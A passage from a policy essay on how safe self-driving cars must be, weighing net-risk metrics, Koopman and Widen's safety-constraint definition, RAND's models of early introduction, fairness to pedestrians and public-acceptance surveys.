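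Waymo's results in Phoenix would have trouble meeting this standard as evidence for London, because Phoenix has different roads and weather, and its human crash rate includes crashes by drunk and distracted American drivers. The consultation cites Waymo's results as a sign that current systems outperform the average driver, but adds that future deployments in Britain may differ. The principle would presumably also apply to a model driver based on recordings of American volunteers.

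The draft doesn't ban foreign evidence, and banning it would be wasteful. A test of how far away a camera can detect a pedestrian on a wet night should be useful in any country with similar rain. Evidence about how people react to a car is harder to transfer. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, combined crash reports from California with records of emergency braking by driverless taxis in China, and linked risk to conditions such as multi-lane roads and bad weather. A British regulator could use these conditions to choose what to test, but would still need to find out how British drivers behave when a taxi brakes suddenly in front of them.

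The draft doesn't define "comparable", so a company might argue that data from Leeds are good enough for Birmingham. Using figures from the city itself would avoid that argument, but the Department for Transport expects gaps in some police forces' data to make local comparisons less reliable, even though they should matter little for national trends. If a force recorded only half of its area's minor crashes, human drivers there would look safer than they are, as they may in San Francisco, and a good car could fail the comparison.

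## Can a car that crashes less than people still be unsafe?

Suppose researchers overcame all these problems with the data and found that driverless cars had cut a country's road deaths from 100 a year to 60. Deaths inside vehicles had fallen from 80 to 30, but pedestrian deaths had risen from 20 to 30. (These figures are invented.) The cars are safe on the outcome reading, because 40 fewer people die each year. But ten more pedestrians die each year, and pedestrians now make up half of all deaths, up from a fifth.

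In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, argue that causing less total harm than human drivers isn't enough to make a driverless car safe. They agree that it must cause no more harm overall, but they think the industry treats this condition as the whole of safety.

### What a total can hide

The total number of crashes doesn't show who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen cite Goodall, a transport researcher, who doubted that people would accept self-driving cars that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, a net saving of 900 lives. Koopman and Widen expect the strongest objections when the extra harm falls on people who are already vulnerable, such as children, road workers or people with poor sight.

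In one of their hypothetical cases, total deaths halve, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They admit this is unlikely. But deaths with a single cause probably have a single remedy, and it is hard to forgive a company that knows the cause and doesn't fix it.

A low crash total can also be due to a car's automatic braking rather than its ADS. Suppose that over some distance the average car, which is fairly old, has 100 crashes. A new car with automatic emergency braking has 70 when a person drives it and 90 when the ADS does. The company can truthfully claim that its cars crash 10 per cent less than average, although switching on the ADS adds 20 crashes. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an estimate that early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed 11 per cent more with it on than off. Waymo's lead doesn't seem to come from having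 newer cars, since it hardly shrank when the insurance study compared them with recent models.

The total doesn't count under the reasonable-driver test either. Koopman and Widen imagine cars that reduce pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent but cause every remaining death by rolling through a stop sign. They argue that saving a thousand lives does not entitle anyone to commit one homicide.

Koopman and Widen also don't want companies to count only the crashes their cars are to blame for. In one of their examples, based on a 2022 crash, a robotaxi turns across a multi-lane road at night in front of a speeding driver. Its software predicts that the driver will turn, because the lane markings require it. When he carries straight on, the robotaxi makes an emergency stop in his path. He may bear most of the blame, but a careful driver in the robotaxi's place would have let him go by. They would therefore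 require a company's cars to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes.

Regulators tend to look at individual features of how a car drives. American recalls usually concern one dangerous behaviour, such as Tesla's rolling stops, whatever the car's overall record. The usual British test is whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. A fleet with half the human crash rate could still fail that test if it sometimes hit parked fire engines and a week of programming would prevent it, because there would be no good reason to accept the danger to firefighters.

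Koopman and Widen also want companies to follow the industry's own safety standards, such as ISO 26262 and UL 4600, which American law doesn't require them to do. These standards mostly require engineers to look for hazards and deal with them, and don't prescribe a technology, so companies make a weak objection when they sometimes say that standards stifle innovation. But following a standard is better seen as evidence of safety than as part of what "safe" means, because a company could comply with all of them and still choose too high a speed for passing the parked vans.

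Koopman and Widen's last concern is fairness in a wider sense. After Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, a court sentenced the test operator to probation, while prosecutors brought no criminal charge against the company. Koopman and Widen use the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this, where the nearest human takes the blame for a badly run system. They also object to companies testing immature cars in poor neighbourhoods. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning, but note that the district is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls. Without knowing the district's share of the city's calls, we can't tell whether 11 is a lot.

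### Safety as a set of limits

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen turn these objections into a definition. A system is acceptable if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". A safety constraint is "a limitation imposed on risk or other aspects of the system by stakeholder requirements", and the stakeholders include anyone who might suffer a loss. One constraint might cap total deaths, another might cap pedestrian deaths, and others might concern particular behaviours, such as driving through stop signs.

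They also broaden the definitions of "risk" and "loss". Risk covers patterns of losses as well as single events, and depends on how much the consequences matter to the people affected. Losses include harm to property, animals and the environment, as well as indirect harm, such as a stalled robotaxi holding up an ambulance. Harm counts as a loss even if somebody else was to blame.

A net-risk test allows a designer to let ten more pedestrians die to save fifty people in cars. The new definition forbids that trade if one of its limits is a maximum of 20 pedestrian deaths. The cars in the invented country would meet the limit on total deaths but fail the one on pedestrian deaths, even if they saved still more car occupants.

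This definition lets people who mean different things by "safe" each contribute a limit. But it doesn't supply the limits or guarantee that any car can meet all of them. Koopman and Widen accept that a limit might even increase total harm.

Protecting every group is also difficult in practice. Suppose an ADS is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, and a separate test for each group has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding it worse off. If the tests are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one group will wrongly appear worse off. A regulator would therefore have to name the groups in advance and keep the list short, which would leave some people outside every protected group.

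### What waiting could cost

The best-known argument for judging driverless cars by total deaths comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND, an American research organisation. In their 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*, they ask how many people would die if regulators kept driverless cars off the market until the cars were nearly perfect.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe the model behind it. In essence, the model adds up for each year:

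deaths = (human miles × human death rate) + (driverless miles × driverless death rate)

The model then compares the result with a future in which people do all the driving. The user has to supply the assumptions, including how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when and how widely people adopt driverless cars, how much extra travel the cars encourage, and how safe they are at first and later on. The user also decides whether cars already on the road can receive improvements. Kalra and Groves state that the model doesn't predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly the cars will improve.

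RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios:

| | Introduce early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when introduced | 10% safer than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Later safety | About 90% safer by 2035 | – |
| Driverless cars reach 80% of miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

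On these assumptions, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. The early cars drive more miles, which provides more data for improving them, and they become about 90 per cent safer than people five years before the other cars go on sale.

Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios the researchers ran, and over the near term in most of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* gives the long term as 30 years and the near term as 15. Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company. RAND discloses this and says he had no influence on the report, which other researchers reviewed before publication.

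### If the cars don't learn faster

A much cruder model shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year, and driverless cars take over half of all driving as soon as they go on sale. If regulators wait, cars that are 90 per cent safer than human drivers go on sale after 20 years. Over a 30-year period these cars save 45 lives a year for 10 years, or 450. If regulators allow the cars immediately, the result depends on what happens next:

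| What happens after early introduction | Lives saved in 30 years |
|---|---|
| The cars start 10% safer and become 90% safer after 10 years | 950 |
| They start 10% safer and take 20 years, the same as if regulators had waited | 550 |
| They take 20 years, and a backlash then halves their share of driving | 325 |
| They take 20 years, and until then are really 10% more dangerous than people | 350 |
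| They start 10% safer and never improve | 150 |

Without faster learning, the advantage of early introduction falls from 500 lives to 100. Early introduction still saves lives because cars that are slightly safer than people prevent a few deaths every year that would happen if their introduction were delayed.

The case for allowing cars on the road once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers depends on their being safer from the start, which a regulator could hardly know. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 25 billion miles to have a 50 per cent chance of clearly showing a 10 per cent improvement. That is roughly ninety times as far as Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. In practice, the rule would allow cars that might be 10 per cent worse. Kalra herself asks how anyone would know that a car had reached a given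 level of safety.

The last row of the table presents a different problem. Companies improve their cars partly because they gather data and partly because a regulator won't approve them otherwise. If approval at 10 per cent removed the regulatory pressure to improve, a strict standard could save more lives than a lenient one. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all of RAND's scenarios, so presumably none of them included such a case.

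RAND's Kalra warns that the backlash from one crash could halt the industry, and says the right safety standard is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". This is considerably more cautious than the lesson people often take from the RAND report.

Events since then fit neither scenario well. Waymo achieved its low injury crash rate with a few thousand taxis in selected cities, without mass sales of barely better cars. But Waymo learned on public roads, among people who hadn't agreed to it, so its record doesn't support keeping the cars in a laboratory either.

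Kalra and Groves's proposal avoids the hardest case for their opponents. Suppose the first cars are 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers but learn so quickly that they become 90 per cent safer after 10 years. In the crude model, they would save 850 lives, 400 more than waiting would, but they would also kill 50 people in the first decade who would otherwise have lived. Koopman and Widen regard this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. The people who gain may not yet have been born, and the company can't be sure that the improvement will ever come.

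### Harm to people who gain nothing

Can a lower total justify the ten extra pedestrian deaths in the invented country? Most people both walk and ride, so it helps to look at the risk to each person. Suppose the country has a million people who all walk equally far, and 200,000 of them never travel by car. The company could release the cars already described, version A, or it could release version B, which brakes more readily for people near the kerb. Version B is safer for pedestrians, but other vehicles rear-end it more often.

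| | Human driving | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in vehicles | 80 | 30 | 45 |
| Pedestrian deaths | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| All deaths | 100 | 60 | 65 |
| Yearly risk to someone who rides and walks, per million | 120 | 67.5 | 76.25 |
| Yearly risk to someone who only walks, per million | 20 | 30 | 20 |

Eight of A's ten extra pedestrian deaths are among people who also ride in cars. Those people still benefit overall from A, because riding has become so much safer. The 200,000 people who only walk face 50% more risk and don't benefit from safer riding.

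Imposing a risk on people who haven't agreed to it may be acceptable if the risk is mutual and everyone benefits from the arrangement. Forbidding it entirely would be too strict, because human drivers already kill 20 pedestrians a year in this country and such a rule would ban all driving. A person who drives to work and walks home from the pub both imposes risks and faces them. Someone who never rides in a car only faces them, although she may still benefit from deliveries and buses.

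Some philosophers ask who has the strongest individual complaint instead of adding up gains across many people. Each rider faces an extra risk of 52.5 in a million if the regulator rejects A and people go on driving, while each person who only walks faces an extra risk of 10 in a million if the regulator approves it. The riders have the stronger complaint, so on this approach too the regulator should approve A, provided the only alternative is human driving.

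The answer changes once B is an option. Choosing A over B adds 10 in a million to the risk of people who only walk, while choosing B over A adds 8.75 in a million to everyone else's. The people who only walk now have the stronger complaint, which favors B even though five more people would die each year than with A. Someone who judges by total deaths would still choose A. The two methods would agree if the figures were slightly different, but the comparison suggests that pedestrians have a much better case against a car when the company could have built a fairer one.

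The official recommendations differ in how strict they are. A 2020 European Commission report, by Jean-François Bonnefon and other experts, recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. It also suggests the cars should help correct existing inequalities in risk. Taken literally, the first recommendation would rule out A even if B didn't exist, and 40 more people would die each year than necessary. Britain's draft principles forbid only a "disproportionate" increase, so officials could accept A if nothing fairer were available. They might also ask the company to pay for better crossings, or for cheap rides for people who can't drive, so that fewer people bore the risk without benefiting.

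Customers probably won't choose B on their own, because A is safer for them. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, cites Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's study of a related problem. People in that study hoped others would buy cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers at all costs.

Koopman and Widen are stricter about what a car may do during a crash. They suggest that once a car is likely to hit someone, it should be allowed to reduce the harm, but not by endangering anyone who isn't already in its path. It couldn't swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They accept that this rule won't always minimise harm, but think it defensible until people agree on a better one. One reason for the stricter rule is that swerving endangers a particular person,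 while nobody knows in advance whom version A will kill.

### How safe people want machines to be

Regulators could also ask the public how much risk they would accept. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China. The researchers randomly assigned each person to judge either human-driven or self-driving traffic, rather than asking how many times safer a machine should be. Participants read statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes", with varying frequencies, and rated each risk as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable.

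The researchers fitted a curve for each group to show how the share of people who accepted a risk fell as the risk rose, then compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups accepted. Half the participants accepted about 2.1 deaths a year per million people from human drivers, but only 0.5 from self-driving cars. Across different levels of acceptance, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, meaning 75 to 80 per cent fewer deaths.

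China's actual death rate was about 188 per million, roughly 90 times what half the participants would accept from human drivers. They were in effect calling the roads they use every day intolerable. Half of them also wanted self-driving cars to be more than a hundred times safer than current traffic, but this seems to express a wish rather than a condition for using the cars. The four- to fivefold difference between the two groups' answers is more informative, because wishful answers would affect both groups.

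In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues surveyed 549 people in South Korea and found a similar ratio for deaths, 5.5 compared with 4.7 in China. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. Interviewers recruited people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, so neither sample represents its country. In another test, 120 young Koreans imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They accepted its risk about as readily as another group accepted an average human driver's, but they were more afraid of it.

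In the first of three studies in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), 1,745 Americans used a slider to show how much safer than average a ride-sharing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer, the level in RAND's early scenario. The participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 per cent. People who rated their own driving more highly required a self-driving car to be safer before they would ride in it.

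The second study asked 896 people to rank themselves and the car against other drivers. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of other drivers. At all but the lowest levels of safety, people were less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe human.

In the third study, the researchers told half of 1,925 online participants that people commonly overrate themselves, using driving as one example. This lowered their average self-ranking from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and made them less demanding of human drivers, but had no significant effect on what they demanded of machines. On average, they wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent.

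Newer American surveys measure how people feel about self-driving cars more than how safe they require the cars to be. According to CarSifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey*, six in ten drivers told AAA, a motoring organisation, in January 2025 that they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 53 per cent said they wouldn't ride in one. AAA's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that only 13 per cent considered developing the cars a priority, down from 18 per cent in 2022. The AAA Foundation, which analysed surveys from 2019 to 2025, found that drivers' preferences were shifting towards driver assistance. A regulator can't tell from these results whether people would change their minds about a car with, say, a fifth of the human crash rate.

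### Bias or reasonable caution?

Shariff and colleagues blame two biases. One is overconfidence, and the other is "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to rely on a computer even when it does as well as a person. The evidence for overconfidence is good, but more of it comes from the second study than the first. Most drivers can be safer than average, as in the invented town, but only half can rank in the top half.

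Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the demand, because people who lowered their opinion of their own driving still wanted the same level of safety from the car. Shariff and colleagues attribute the rest to aversion to algorithms, but they didn't ask people why they wanted it, so they can't tell whether people had good reasons or an irrational dislike.

People may have good reasons to want a self-driving car to be safer than a human driver. The researchers told people how safe the car was, but a sensible person may doubt such a claim about a new machine and want a margin in case it is wrong. Liu and colleagues found that people accepted the car's risk less than the human driver's even when the two were described as equally safe, and that lower trust accounted for the difference while fear did not. This is at least as consistent with doubt about the claim as with prejudice. People may also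 worry about a software fault shared by a whole fleet, and careful drivers have reason not to switch to a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver.

Other reasons are harder to defend. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment on "betrayal aversion", the dislike of being harmed by something that is supposed to protect us. People preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of failing to one with a 1 per cent chance of failing, because the second also had a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. Unless that harm was far worse than going unprotected, they were choosing the more dangerous vaccine. People who turn down a much safer car because a computer might kill them may be making the same mistake.

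The demand is also less extreme than it appears. A car safer than 79 per cent of drivers would be roughly as good as the careful and competent drivers in the invented town, who do 30 per cent of the driving. British law already uses such a driver as its benchmark. Waymo's cars are between five and six times as safe as the average driver, judging by their reported injury crash rate. That is more than the participants in China and South Korea wanted, although Waymo hasn't yet shown the same for deaths. In 2021 Shariff and colleagues worried that such standards might be unrealistically high, but they no longer seem so for Waymo on city streets.

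A reasonable personal standard doesn't necessarily make a good law. Someone who won't ride in a self-driving car until it is safer than 79 per cent of drivers is choosing only for herself. If regulators imposed her standard on everyone, a tired driver couldn't take a robotaxi that fell short of it, even if he would be safer in it than driving. Pedestrians can't opt out of the risk from these cars, so they have a stronger claim to a legal limit on it, whatever passengers are willing to accept.
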